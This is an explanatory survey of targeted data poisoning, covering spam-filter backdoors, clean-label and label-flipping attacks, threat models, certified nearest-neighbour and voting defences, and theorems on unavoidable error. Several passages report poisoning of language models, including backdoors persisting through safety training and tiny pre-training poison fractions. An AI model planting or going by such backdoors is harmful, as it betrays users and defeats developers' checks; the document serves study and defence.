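# Is vulnerability to targeted data poisoning inherent to machine learning or removable?

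## How poisoned training data changes a model

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of a machine-learning model's training data. In targeted poisoning, the attacker wants the model to fail on chosen inputs, such as one loan application or every email that carries a certain mark, and stay accurate on everything else. Attackers have an opening because developers scrape the public web, take labels from users and build on models that other people trained. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, which closes a US intelligence research programme on hidden behaviour in AI models, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) call it impractical for any single organisation to vet all this outside material.

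### Fitting a function to examples

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns a label. For a spam filter, the input is an email and the label is "spam" or "not spam". A learner is the whole procedure that turns a training set of labelled examples into a model. It searches a class of candidate functions for one that fits the examples.

*On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) sets this out in the standard notation. The training set is a sample S = (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ) drawn independently from an unknown distribution D, where each xᵢ is an input and yᵢ its label. The empirical error of a function h is the share of the n examples on which h(xᵢ) differs from yᵢ. Its population loss is the probability that h gets a fresh example from D wrong. Users care about the population loss, but the learner can only measure the empirical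 error. The simplest method is therefore empirical risk minimisation, which returns the function in the class that makes the fewest training errors, in the hope that it generalises, meaning that it does as well on new inputs.

Neural networks follow this recipe loosely. Training lowers a smooth measure of error through many small adjustments to the network's weights, instead of comparing every candidate. The recipe also applies to language models, where the input in pre-training is a stretch of text and the label is whatever comes next.

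A low training error is less trustworthy when the class of functions is richer, because a class that can fit any labels will also fit labels that follow no rule. The VC dimension measures this richness as the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Suppose a spam filter only counts the exclamation marks in an email and marks everything above some cut-off as spam. Moving the cut-off can give any single email either label. But if one email has three exclamation marks and another has ten, no cut-off marks the first as spam and the second as legitimate, so the VC dimension is 1. Now suppose the filter uses two measurements per email, so that each email is a point in a plane, and any straight line can divide spam from the rest. Three points that do not lie on one line can take all eight possible labellings. Four points never can take every labelling. If they form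 a square, for instance, no straight line separates one diagonal pair of corners from the other. The VC dimension is therefore 3. The number of unpoisoned examples a learner needs for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the VC dimension.

All of this assumes that the training examples come from the same source as the inputs the model will later receive. Hanneke and colleagues note that tampering breaks this assumption, so the usual guarantees no longer hold.

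### A backdoor in a spam filter

A backdoor is behaviour planted in training that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, the trigger. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) illustrates this with a spam filter. The attacker takes typical spam, adds a small mark that a reader would not notice, and gets these messages into the training set with the label "not spam". The filter learns to associate the mark with legitimate mail. The attacker can then put the same mark on new spam, and most of it will pass.

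Suppose the training set holds 10,000 correctly labelled emails without the mark and 100 spam emails that carry it and are labelled "not spam". One function in the class sorts all the unmarked mail correctly but ignores the mark, so it gets all 100 poisoned messages wrong. If the class also contains a function that treats unmarked mail identically but returns "not spam" whenever the mark is present, that function makes no training errors, and empirical risk minimisation will not choose the first one. A learner might still fit the poisoned messages through some other peculiarity, so a handful of them may not be enough to make it use the mark. If the poisoned messages are numerous and varied enough, the mark is what they have in common.

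The clean function and the backdoored one give the same answers on ordinary mail, which does not contain the mark. Testing on ordinary mail therefore cannot distinguish them, however large the test.

The amount of honest mail doesn't affect the comparison either. With a million honest emails instead of 10,000, the function that ignores the mark still makes 100 errors and the backdoored one still makes none. Manoj and Blum prove a version of this in their setting, where the attack can succeed even when the corrupted share of the training set is vanishingly small, as long as the number of corrupted examples is large enough. Their learner minimises training errors exactly, but real training does so only approximately, so whether a hundred messages in a million would affect an actual neural network has to be tested by experiment.

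The learning algorithm works normally in these attacks. It fits a correlation that is present in its training data, which is also how models pick up accidental shortcuts. Reese and colleagues give the example of a model that always associates cows with grassy backgrounds, and they warn that attackers could exploit such natural flaws just as they exploit planted ones.

### Forms of targeted poisoning

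A backdoor requires the attacker to manipulate both the training data and the input at deployment. According to NIST (2025), the US standards agency, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require both. This requirement is a serious obstacle for an attacker who cannot change the input, but not for a spammer, who writes the incoming mail anyway.

In instance-targeted poisoning, the attacker aims at one particular test input, known in advance, and does not alter it. Hanneke and colleagues give the example of a loan applicant who tampers with the bank's training data so that his own application succeeds. In an early experiment on real spam-filtering software, described in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2011), Huang, Joseph and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, which scores each word by how often it appears in spam and in legitimate mail. To get one specific legitimate email blocked,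 the attacker sent spam containing words likely to occur in it. Once the filter had trained on that spam, it treated those words as evidence of spam and was more likely to block the email. The attacker did not need to know the whole email; the experiment assumed a 50% chance of guessing each word correctly.

Authors define "targeted poisoning" differently. NIST uses the term only for attacks on unmodified inputs and lists backdoors separately. A broader definition includes both, because both leave the model's general accuracy intact.

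Attacks also differ in whether the attacker controls the labels. In the spam example, the poisoned messages carry wrong labels, which a careful person rereading the training set could in principle spot. Poisoning a model is easy for an attacker who controls the labels. NIST describes label flipping as effective for targeted poisoning, since the model will learn a wrong label if the attacker inserts several examples that carry it. Researchers have therefore concentrated on the harder clean-label case, where the attacker supplies inputs but someone honest labels them. Malware detection works this way, since anyone can submit a file to a shared threat database and antivirus tools then assign the label.

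Correctly labelled examples can also do harm, though how they do so is less obvious. One method is what Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) call feature collision in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*. A neural network converts each image into an internal list of features and separates classes by those features rather than by raw pixels. An image can look to any person like an ordinary member of one class but have features very close to those of a target image from another class. A network that learns the correct label for the poisoned image then tends to give the target the same label, which is wrong for the target. Correctly labelled examples can also be used to plant backdoors, known as clean-label backdoors, though NIST notes that these typically need more poisoned examples than backdoors with false labels.

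### What targeted poisoning is not

Indiscriminate poisoning is meant to ruin the model for everyone. Huang and colleagues also did this to SpamBayes, using messages that contained a dictionary's worth of words, so that legitimate mail of every kind began to look like spam. Such attacks can do great damage, but NIST points out that a developer who monitors accuracy will usually see the drop.

An attacker creates an adversarial example by altering a test input until a finished model, often one trained on clean data, makes an error. This requires no tampering with training. A backdoor trigger also alters the test input, but it works because the attacker poisoned the training data earlier.

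An attacker can also sabotage a model directly. Reese and colleagues distinguish data poisoning from changes to a model's weights and from changes to its architecture, where the harmful part is in the design of the network. NIST adds control of the training code to these forms of sabotage. An attacker with this kind of access doesn't need a weakness in learning, since any software can be sabotaged by rewriting it. The distinction matters when interpreting older evidence such as BadNets, the 2017 work that introduced backdoors in image classifiers. Cinà and colleagues place it in a scenario where the victim outsources the entire training run to the attacker. BadNets used mislabelled images to insert the backdoor, so the result does bear on data poisoning, but an attacker who runs the training has far more freedom than one who can only add examples to a data set.

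### The threat model

A threat model states what the attacker knows and can do. Results that look contradictory often rest on different choices here, and the main ones are these:

- What the attacker sees. A white-box attacker knows the training data, the model's design and the training settings; a black-box attacker knows almost nothing, and gray-box attackers fall anywhere in between. Cinà and colleagues add knowledge of the test inputs, which papers often leave implicit although some attacks work only on the exact inputs they were built for. Theorists tend to assume the worst. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, gave their adversary unlimited computing power and full view of the learner's internal state.
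- Whether the attacker adds examples or replaces them. Manoj and Blum let the attacker add examples to an untouched clean set. In the model of Hanneke and colleagues the attacker replaces existing ones, which is stronger in one respect: the attacker can also delete the honest examples that would have protected the target.
- How many examples the attacker controls. Some authors fix a number and others a share of the training set.
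- At which stage the corrupted data enter. A developer may train a classifier from scratch, or take an existing feature extractor, freeze it and train only the final layer. Language models pass through pre-training on scraped text, then instruction tuning on sample answers, then often a stage in which people compare outputs and a separate reward model learns to predict their preferences. Each stage has its own suppliers of data. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, describes poison that enters the reward model and passes from there into the language model during later training.

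With these choices fixed, one can define vulnerability exactly. Hanneke and colleagues allow the attacker to replace at most a fraction η of the n training examples and define the adversarial risk of a learner as

Pr [ some S′ that differs from S in at most ηn examples makes the learner err on x ],

where the probability runs over the random draw of the clean sample S and of the test example (x, y). The attacker sees x before choosing S′. The quantity is easy to misread. An adversarial risk of 20 percent does not describe one poisoned model that gets a fifth of its inputs wrong. It means that on average, for a fifth of inputs, an attacker who knew the input beforehand could have prepared a poisoned training set for that input alone.

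Real attackers rarely have such power. NIST considers poisoning difficult in practice because it takes some control over training, and the incidents it documents all involve systems that kept learning from new submissions. One was Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which the company took down within a day in 2016, and another was Gmail's spam filter, which attackers hit with campaigns of millions of emails. The case closest to targeted poisoning occurred at VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, where near-identical submissions caused one ransomware family to be misclassified.

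### How researchers measure an attack

Two numbers describe the outcome. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs that the attacker has not altered. The attack success rate is the share of targeted or triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. If the poisoned spam filter sorts 98 percent of ordinary mail correctly and lets through 90 of 100 new marked spam messages, its clean accuracy is 98 percent and the attack success rate is 90 percent. The attack success rate should be compared with the rate for an unpoisoned model, since a filter that misses 5 percent of spam without any poisoning would score 5 percent. An instance-targeted attack has a single target and either succeeds or fails, so experimenters repeat it on many targets. Huang and colleagues averaged their results across 200 targets.

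Two more numbers describe the attacker's effort. The poison count is the number of corrupted examples, and the poison fraction is their share of the training set. In the invented spam case, the count is 100 and the fraction is just under 1 percent. If there were a million honest emails, the count would still be 100, but the fraction would fall to 0.01 percent.

Most papers report the amount of poison an attack needs as a fraction of the training data, and these fractions have shrunk a great deal. Cinà and colleagues, who mainly reviewed attacks on image classifiers, counted anything up to 10 percent as small. Among the language-model results that Reese and colleagues collect, an attack on human-feedback data needed about 5 percent of the labels to be wrong. Poisoning 0.1 percent of the pre-training data was enough for three of four attack aims to persist measurably through later training,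 and 0.001 percent was enough for the crudest aim, making the model useless on demand. In a corpus of a hundred million documents, 0.001 percent is a thousand documents.

### From malicious noise to language models

Theoretical work on poisoning preceded the attacks. In *Learning Disjunction of Conjunctions*, Valiant (1985) considered an adversary who invents each training example with some fixed probability, and suspected that learning might be feasible only when such errors are very rare. Kearns and Li (1988, expanded 1993) asked how high an error rate any learner could withstand. Their adversary wanted to spoil the model as a whole, not its output on a particular test input. Researchers then attacked working security tools, including automatic worm-signature generators in 2006 and spam filters in 2008. In 2011 and 2012, Battista Biggio and co-workers poisoned support vector machines, then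 a standard type of classifier, first by flipping labels and then by optimising the poisoned examples mathematically. Backdoors in neural networks date from 2017, and *Poison Frogs!* introduced clean-label attacks on image classifiers in 2018. Work has since moved to language models, where researchers have planted behaviour that survived later safety training. The notion of a trigger has also broadened. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) lists attacks triggered by a topic or type of situation rather than a fixed word or phrase, which leaves a defender with no single pattern to search for.

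## What inherent and removable mean, and what evidence separates them

Someone who calls vulnerability to targeted poisoning inherent may mean that every possible learner has it, that every accurate learner has it, or only that neural networks have it. These claims need different evidence, and a defender would respond differently to each.

### Four claims

The claims differ in which learners they cover:

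- Unavoidable weakness: for every learner, there is some task and some attack that makes it fail.
- Price-of-accuracy weakness: for every learner that reaches a stated accuracy with a stated amount of data and computation, there is an attack that makes it fail. Less accurate or more expensive learners may escape.
- Method-specific weakness: for every learner in a certain family, there is an attack that makes it fail, but some learner outside the family does the same task as well and resists.
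- Setup-specific weakness: the attack works in one setup and stops working when an incidental detail changes, such as whether the developer freezes the feature extractor.

Each claim also needs a limit on the attacker, since nobody can learn from a training set that the attacker wrote entirely. How that limit grows with the training set can reverse the answer. In *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning*, Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021) proved that any class of functions learnable from clean data stays learnable under attack if the poisoned fraction shrinks towards zero as the training set grows, assuming that some function in the class makes no errors on clean data. If the fraction stays constant, however small, this fails for some classes.

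The question has to include accuracy because a learner can be unaffected by poison and still be useless. For example, a spam filter that answers "not spam" to everything ignores its training data, so poison can't change its output, but it lets all spam through. This filter is a counterexample to the claim that every learner is vulnerable if "fail" means that poison changes the model's answer. If "fail" means that the answer is wrong, the filter already fails on every spam message without an attack.

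Theorists deal with such learners in different ways. Gao and colleagues define robustness on a given example as the smallest number of changes to the training data that makes the learner err there, which is zero if the learner already errs. A filter that always answers "not spam" therefore scores zero on every spam message and infinity on every legitimate one. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, restrict their claims to "plausible" learners. In one of their examples, swapping two labels throughout the training set must also swap the learner's predictions, which rules out the constant filter.

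Claims that defending against poisoning must reduce accuracy are easy to overstate, because a trade-off within one method may not apply to others. *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (Granziol, 2026) studies kernel ridge regression, which predicts from a weighted sum of an input's similarities to the training examples. The defence penalises models whose error changes sharply when the input changes slightly. Granziol proves that a stronger penalty always leaves the model less able to fit its training data, and calls this trade-off unavoidable. But the proof covers only this penalty, at every strength, in this kind of model, and other learning methods could do better. It also measures fit to the training labels, some of which are the attacker's, so a worse fit need not mean lower accuracy on clean data. The evidence for a loss of accuracy on test data comes from Granziol's experiments with image networks,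 where a stronger penalty always reduced it.

A different adjustment may have no drawback. Wang and colleagues started with a defence that trains many models on separate parts of the data and takes a majority vote. They changed only the augmentation, the random alterations developers apply to training images. This doubled the defence's certified robustness on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and tripled it on a set of traffic signs, with no loss of accuracy.

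Researchers had already sorted the possible explanations for adversarial examples in a similar way. In *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018) listed four possible reasons why all known classifiers were vulnerable: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computation, or nobody has found the right algorithm yet. *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (2019) splits the computational reason in two: a robust classifier might be too slow to run, or quick to run but too slow to find.

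Bubeck and colleagues also discuss a method-specific weakness that had looked more general. Other researchers had trained neural networks to tell which of two concentric spheres a point lay on, in high-dimensional space, and found adversarial examples near most points. A classifier that measures the point's distance from the centre solves the same task robustly. The difficulty came from the structure of the network.

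### A nearest-neighbour example

A k-nearest-neighbour classifier keeps the whole training set. To label a new input, it finds the k closest stored examples and takes a majority vote of their labels. Suppose a spam filter works this way, and a legitimate email arrives whose eleven closest stored emails are all legitimate.

With k = 1, an attacker who knows the email in advance can get it blocked by planting one near-copy labeled "spam", because the copy becomes the closest example. With k = 11, each planted copy gets one vote and pushes the most distant genuine email out of the eleven. Five copies leave the vote at 6 to 5 for "not spam", so the attacker needs six to get the email blocked.

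Jia, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, prove the general rule. If the leading label has a votes and the runner-up has b, the prediction survives any

⌈(a − b)/2⌉ − 1

changes to the training set, where the brackets mean rounding up. This gives 0 for a single neighbour and 5 for eleven unanimous ones. The reason is that one change to the training set can switch at most one vote, and switching a vote narrows the lead by two. The rule holds whether the attacker adds, removes or alters examples.

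So the weakness to a single planted email is specific to the method. It affects learners that label an email by its single closest training example. A learner that uses a vote among the eleven closest examples classifies the targeted email correctly.

Now suppose a rare kind of legitimate email arrives, such as an appeal from a small charity that reads a lot like spam. The training set contains four genuine emails like it, and the next seven closest are spam. With k = 1, the filter classifies the email correctly. Raising k to 11 protected common mail, but here the spam emails outvote the genuine ones 7 to 4, and the filter blocks a legitimate email although nobody has attacked it.

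This drawback depends on the choice of k. With k = 7, the charity's emails are classified correctly by 4 votes to 3, and the common email is still classified correctly despite three planted ones. But an attacker who can replace just one of a charity email's four genuine neighbours with a planted "spam" email changes the vote to 3 to 4. Proving that every accurate learner has this problem would require showing that no rule can distinguish a few genuine examples of a rare kind from a few planted ones.

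The same trade-off appears in experiments. Gao and colleagues used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images. As k increased, the average number of changes needed to cause an error rose almost linearly, while clean accuracy fell slightly. With a large k, accuracy stayed around 80 percent even when the attacker could replace 100 training images for each target. Jia and colleagues also found, on MNIST and CIFAR-10, that a smaller k gave higher clean accuracy but made guaranteed accuracy fall faster as the amount of poison grew.

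### What each kind of evidence can prove

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound over all learners | The weakness is unavoidable for the tasks and the attacker in the theorem | Whether real data resemble those tasks |
| Learner that resists at equal accuracy | Good performance on this task does not require the weakness | Whether the learner needs more data, computation or trusted material, and whether it resists on other tasks |
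| Sweep over setups | Which details the attack depends on | Setups outside the sweep, and better attacks |
| Curve of attack success against poison count | How much poison a particular attack needs, and how far a defence raises that amount | How much the best possible attack would need |
| Adaptive attack | If it succeeds, the defence fails against that amount of poison | Other defences; if it fails, whether a better attack exists |

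In *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025) prove that for every learning rule there exist a data distribution and an adversary that force a certain amount of extra error. This lower bound allows the distribution to depend on the learning rule, so it may be one on which that rule does badly. Their simplest case is a learner that predicts a coin toss from earlier tosses, some of which the attacker has altered. The basic argument uses the coin bias at which that learner's prediction is most sensitive to small changes. A bank's loan records may look nothing like these tosses, so a worst-case theorem may not indicate how easily someone could poison the bank's model.

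Bubeck and colleagues have a similar doubt about an older theorem on adversarial examples. The theorem rules out robust classifiers for images, assuming that a sufficiently smooth function generates the images from random noise. But people seem to classify images robustly and with few errors, which suggests that real images do not satisfy this assumption in a useful way.

A resistant learner is evidence that vulnerability is removable only if it is compared with learners of similar clean accuracy, meaning accuracy without an attack. Jia and colleagues compared nearest-neighbour methods with two other certified defences after adjusting each method to have similar clean accuracy. With 1,000 poisoned MNIST images, the guaranteed accuracy of their best method was 22.9% and 40.8% higher than that of the other two. Gao and colleagues found that neural networks lost more accuracy than nearest-neighbour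 classifiers under a simple attack, but the networks started with higher clean accuracy than the nearest-neighbour classifiers with large k. Their result could therefore reflect either a weakness specific to networks or a vulnerability that any equally accurate learner would have.

Even when two learners are equally accurate, the resistant one may owe its resistance partly to data outside its own training set. Jia and colleagues compared images using features from CLIP, a network trained on 400 million image-text pairs, and this improved guaranteed accuracy by 43% when 500 CIFAR-10 training images were poisoned. They assumed that CLIP itself had not been poisoned.

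Measuring an attack's success at only one poison count can mislead. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, ran instance-targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 images of dogs. They compared images that unpoisoned models classify correctly at almost every stage of training with images that those models often get wrong. When the attacker controlled 1 percent of the training set, about 500 images, the attack succeeded on 96 percent of the first group and 99 percent of the second. At 0.1 percent, about 50 images, the rates were 26 and 66 percent. Testing only at 1 percent would have suggested that the choice of target hardly matters.

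Averages over targets have the same problem. In 900 attacks on images of planes, Xu and colleagues measured an average success rate of 79 percent. But 59 percent of the attacks succeeded in every trial, and 17 percent succeeded in fewer than two trials out of five. Researchers should test an attack on the hardest targets to show that it works on anyone, and test a defence on the most vulnerable targets to show that it protects everyone.

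Defences also need to be tested at a range of poison counts. If a defence raises the count needed for a successful attack from 50 to 500, testing only at 50 will make the weakness seem to have gone. *SoK* (2025), an evaluation of backdoor defences across data sets, models and poison fractions, found that their protection declined nonlinearly as the fraction rose. It also criticises papers that don't report the attack's success rate when no defence is used. Readers of such a paper can't tell whether the defence stopped the attack or the attack never worked in that setup.

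### Two invalid inferences

The failure of one defence doesn't show that every defence must fail. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) attacked systems that filter out unusual training examples before training. Their attacks, which were indiscriminate rather than targeted, got past a broad range of filters. With 3 percent poison, the error rate rose from 3 to 24 percent for a spam classifier and from 12 to 29 percent for a film review classifier. This is strong evidence against those filters, but it doesn't rule out a defence that works in some other way. Koh and colleagues concluded that the field needed better defences.

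A theorem that shows a whole family of learners is vulnerable may not apply to learners outside that family. Hanneke and colleagues studied tasks on which no function in the class is perfect, and proved that a small amount of poison can push the error of any deterministic learner close to 100 percent. Chornomaz and colleagues showed that randomised learners can avoid this near-total failure. Their learner picks a function at random, with a strong preference for functions that make few training errors, and its extra error stays small when there is little poison. A version of it keeps this guarantee even when the attacker sees the random choices in advance.

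Some families of learning algorithms are so broad that avoiding them would be difficult in practice. Bubeck and colleagues constructed an easily learned task for which a modest number of examples contains enough information to find a classifier that resists adversarial examples. They proved that any algorithm that learns only from approximate averages over the data would need an exponential number of queries to find such a classifier. Logistic regression, support vector machines and the usual training method for neural networks all learn this way. Nearest-neighbour methods don't, so the proof doesn't cover them, although Bubeck and colleagues expect them to struggle as well.

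Conversely, a failed attack does not show that a learner is safe. Many earlier attacks failed against the filters because they took no account of the defence, but Koh and colleagues got past the same filters with attacks designed with them in mind. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) reports a similar failure of defences for models that predict a number instead of a label.

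Trying stronger attacks helps, but the best possible attack can be very hard to find. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker who can only change training labels. They proved that computing the smallest number of changes needed to flip the prediction on a chosen input is NP-complete even for linear classifiers, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. They therefore compute a lower and an upper bound on that number. A successful attack that changes 40 labels gives an upper bound of 40, but 10 changes might be enough. The defender gets a guarantee only from a lower bound, which proves that no attack with fewer changes can succeed.

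In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran the best known indiscriminate attacks on linear classifiers, with poison equal to 3 percent of the clean data. The error rose by less than 4 percentage points on some pairs of handwritten digits, by about 9 on photographs of dogs and fish, and by more than 30 on a collection of emails. The small rise on the digits could have meant that they were hard to poison or that the attacks were weak. To find out, Suya and colleagues worked out the optimal attack for a simplified model of the data and derived upper limits on the damage that any attack could do in more general cases. They found that a data set inherently resists poisoning when its classes lie far apart and vary little, and when the attacker has little freedom in choosing the poisoned examples. These properties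 largely explained the differences between the data sets. The limits apply to average error, so a resistant data set could still contain individual inputs that are easy to target.

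## Errors that no learning method can avoid

A claim about every possible learner needs an exact setting. For instance-targeted poisoning, theorists use a game between an attacker and a learner, which Chornomaz and colleagues write out in steps:

1. The attacker picks a distribution D of labelled examples.
2. A training sample of n examples and one target example (x, y) come independently from D.
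3. The attacker looks at both and changes up to a fraction η of the sample.
4. The learner trains on the changed sample.
5. The learner wins if its model gives x the label y.

A learner's adversarial risk is the probability that it loses this game against the best possible attack. It can lose because its prediction on x was already wrong without the attack, or because the attacker changed a correct one. Hanneke and colleagues therefore split the risk into ordinary error and instability, which is the probability that some permitted change to the sample would alter the prediction. The adversarial risk is at least as large as either of these and at most their sum, so a learner can keep it low only by being both accurate and stable, which is difficult.

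The difficulty depends on how well the class of functions fits the task. In the realisable case, some function in the class labels every honest example correctly. In the agnostic case, such a function may not exist, for instance because one loan applicant can repay while another with an identical application defaults. Theorists measure a learner in the agnostic case by its excess error, which is its adversarial risk minus the error of the best function in the class.

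### Shrinking and constant poison fractions

Gao and colleagues prove that learnable classes stay learnable when the poisoned fraction of the training set shrinks to zero. For the proof, they split the training set into separate groups, train a model on each and take a majority vote. If the attacker can change b of n examples, they use about √(bn) groups of √(n/b) examples each. With a million examples and b = 100, that makes 10,000 groups of 100. Each changed example affects only one group, so the attacker can spoil at most 1 percent of the votes. As n grows and b/n falls, each model becomes more accurate because its group is larger, and the attacker can spoil a smaller share of the votes.

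This stops working when the attacker controls a constant fraction of the training data. At 0.1 percent, a group of 1,000 examples contains one poisoned example on average, so the groups cannot keep growing.

Gao and colleagues prove that no other learner avoids the problem either. Their example uses homogeneous hyperplanes, which are flat boundaries through the origin. The data lie on two horizontal circles in three-dimensional space, one above the origin with positive labels and one below it with negative labels, so a horizontal plane through the origin separates the circles. The attacker flips the training labels on a short arc around the target and on the diametrically opposite arc of the other circle. A tilted plane through the origin fits the new labels perfectly. The changed sample therefore looks just like honest data from another task in the same class, and a learner that would solve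 that task gets the target wrong.

It follows that for any constant poison fraction η, a learner whose error on clean data always goes to zero has an adversarial risk close to 1 on some task. To resist poisoning, a learner has to ignore patterns that a fraction η of the data could fake, so it also misses genuine patterns of that size. Gao and colleagues show that a resistant learner's error on clean data must stay at least of order η on some tasks, no matter how much data it gets. Removing this weakness therefore requires giving up some accuracy, though with 0.1 percent poison the loss may be small.

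### The cost when a perfect classifier exists

Hanneke and colleagues showed that the lowest achievable adversarial risk in the realisable case is of order dη, where d is the VC dimension and η is the poison fraction.

The lower bound comes from rare kinds of input, like the charity appeals that resembled spam. Suppose a filter has to learn labels for d kinds of email, one of them common and each of the others making up a share η/2 of the mail. Because the VC dimension is d, the class can allow every combination of labels, so the labels of the other kinds may give no information about the label of the target's kind. A given rare kind appears about ηn/2 times among n training emails, and at least half the time it appears no more than ηn times, few enough for the attacker to relabel every training email of that kind. The learner then cannot distinguish honest labels from rewritten ones, and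 against the best attack it is right at most half the time. The rare kinds together make up (d − 1)η/2 of the mail, which gives a risk of order dη.

No learning method can reliably distinguish a few genuine examples of a rare kind from a few planted ones. This holds for any class of three or more functions, even if the learner is randomised.

The matching upper bound again comes from a vote. With d = 10, η = 0.1 percent and a million training examples, the attacker can change 1,000 examples. Hanneke and colleagues would split the data into about 7,000 groups of 143 examples, so the attacker can spoil at most a seventh of the groups. They train each model with an older algorithm whose expected error after k clean examples is at most d/(k + 1), here about 7 percent. The poisoned vote can fail only on inputs where at least a sixth of the models trained on clean data are wrong, and the share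 of such inputs is at most six times those models' average error. This gives an upper bound of 42dη on the error. The Lethal Dose Conjecture of Wang and colleagues is also based on the link between how much data a learner needs and how much poisoned data it can tolerate.

For these numbers dη is 1 percent, but that is only an order-of-magnitude estimate of the unavoidable risk. The proved lower bound is dη/32, or 0.03 percent, and the proved upper bound is 42 percent. Hanneke and colleagues did not try to optimise the constants, and they list closing the gap as an open problem. The theorem is more informative about how the risk scales. In the worst case, doubling the poison fraction or the VC dimension roughly doubles the unavoidable risk, as long as the risk is still small.

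### The coin argument

Noisy labels make the attacker's job easier. Chornomaz and colleagues prove that in the agnostic case the best achievable excess error is of order √(dη), up to logarithmic factors. This is larger than dη, because dη is below 1 in any case of interest. With d = 10 and η = 0.1 percent, dη is 1 percent and √(dη) is 10 percent.

The proof starts with a simple task that has a single input, whose label is a coin toss. The coin lands heads with an unknown probability p, its bias. The learner sees n past tosses, some of which the attacker has changed, and predicts the next one. Someone who knew p would always predict the more likely side and be wrong with probability min(p, 1 − p).

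Let F(p) be the probability that the learner predicts heads after training on honest tosses of a coin with bias p. The following argument uses constants chosen for simplicity.

1. An accurate learner has to change its answer within a narrow range of biases. At p = ½ + √η, predicting tails costs 2√η more error than predicting heads. If the learner's excess error without an attack is at most √η/2, it must predict heads at least three quarters of the time there, so F is at least ¾. By symmetry, F is at most ¼ at p = ½ − √η. (A learner with a larger excess error has already lost more than the bound requires.)
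2. Somewhere in this range F must rise quickly. The range has length 2√η, so it divides into about 1/√η pieces of length 2η. F rises by at least ½ in total, so in at least one piece it rises by √η/2 or more.
3. The attacker picks the coin whose bias p* lies in the middle of that piece. Changing about ηn tosses makes the sample look like honest tosses of a coin with bias p* − η or p* + η, whichever the attacker prefers.
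4. If the target toss is heads, the attacker shifts the sample down, and if it is tails, up. The learner now predicts heads less often when heads is right and more often when it is wrong. A short calculation shows that its excess error is at least half of F(p* + η) − F(p* − η), which is at least √η/4.

With η = 0.1 percent, √η is about 3.2 percent, so an accurate learner must switch from mostly tails to mostly heads between biases of 46.8 and 53.2 percent. This range contains about 32 pieces, and in the steepest one the attacker can raise the error by at least 0.8 percentage points. The complete proof gives a somewhat smaller constant, because shifting the bias by η sometimes takes more than ηn changes.

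No choice of F avoids the problem. A learner that switches its prediction gradually as the training data change makes unnecessary errors on honest data, while one that switches sharply lets an attacker change the prediction a lot by altering the data slightly.

Now suppose each training example is a toss of one of d coins, picked at random. About n/d of the examples are tosses of the target coin. The attacker can make all ηn allowed changes to these examples, and so controls a fraction dη of them. Replacing η with dη in the single-coin bound gives √(dη).

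Chornomaz and colleagues point out a gap in this reasoning. The attacker has to fix all the biases before knowing which coin will be the target. If the biases follow a pattern, the learner could estimate the target coin's bias from the other coins, whose tosses are honest. Drawing each bias independently at random closes this gap. Half the time the bias is one of two extreme values near ½ ± √(dη), which penalises learners that switch too gradually. Otherwise it comes from an evenly spaced grid between them, which penalises learners that switch sharply. This random choice works against every learner, so the attacker can do damage on average without knowing which one the victim uses.

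More data does not remove the error. For every learner there is one fixed distribution on which an attacker can force an excess error of order √(dη) at infinitely many sample sizes.

The constants are again loose. For d = 10 and η = 0.1 percent, the proved lower bound is √(dη)/36, or about 0.3 percent. The proved upper bound is above 100 percent, which guarantees nothing, and it falls below 100 percent only when the poison fraction is under about one in 2.5 million. The theorem establishes how the error scales, but the value of √(dη) in this example, 10 percent, does not predict the error of any actual system.

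### Why the learner must be random

Only a randomised learner can reach the √(dη) rate. A deterministic learner might, for example, predict whichever side came up more often in a million tosses of a fair coin. The number of heads has a standard deviation of 500, so it lies within 1,000 of half a million in about 95 percent of samples. An attacker who can change about 1,000 tosses, or 0.1 percent, can nearly always reverse the majority. If the attacker knows the target toss, they can make the learner predict the opposite, so it is wrong about 95 percent of the time.

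Hanneke and colleagues prove that every deterministic learner has such a weak point. The probability that the learner predicts heads changes continuously with the coin's bias. If the learner is right about the coin that always lands heads and the coin that always lands tails, this probability equals ½ at some bias in between. At that bias, almost every sample of n flips is within about √n changes of one that produces the prediction the attacker wants, by a classical inequality about independent random events.

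The abstract by Hanneke and colleagues states the result as an error of at least twice the optimum, while Chornomaz and colleagues describe it as an error close to 1. Both are correct. The proof in the appendix gives an attack that changes about √n examples, up to logarithmic factors, and raises the error to within a constant times 1/n of 1. Since the optimal error in predicting a coin flip is at most ½, an error close to 1 is always about twice the optimum or more. For any sensible learner, though, the attack works on a coin that is close to fair, where even the best prediction is wrong nearly half the time, so it raises the error from about ½ to nearly 1. It does not show that a deterministic learner fails completely on a task with little noise, and Hanneke and colleagues give a deterministic learner whose risk is at most a constant times the optimum plus a constant times dη.

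A randomised learner can do better on the coin by using only a small random sample of the data. If η is 0.1 percent, it picks 1,000 tosses at random and predicts their majority. On average one of them is poisoned, and a single toss decides the majority only a few percent of the time. The small sample also makes the learner worse at judging nearly fair coins, but a wrong call on such a coin adds little error. The losses from poisoning and from the small sample are both of order √η.

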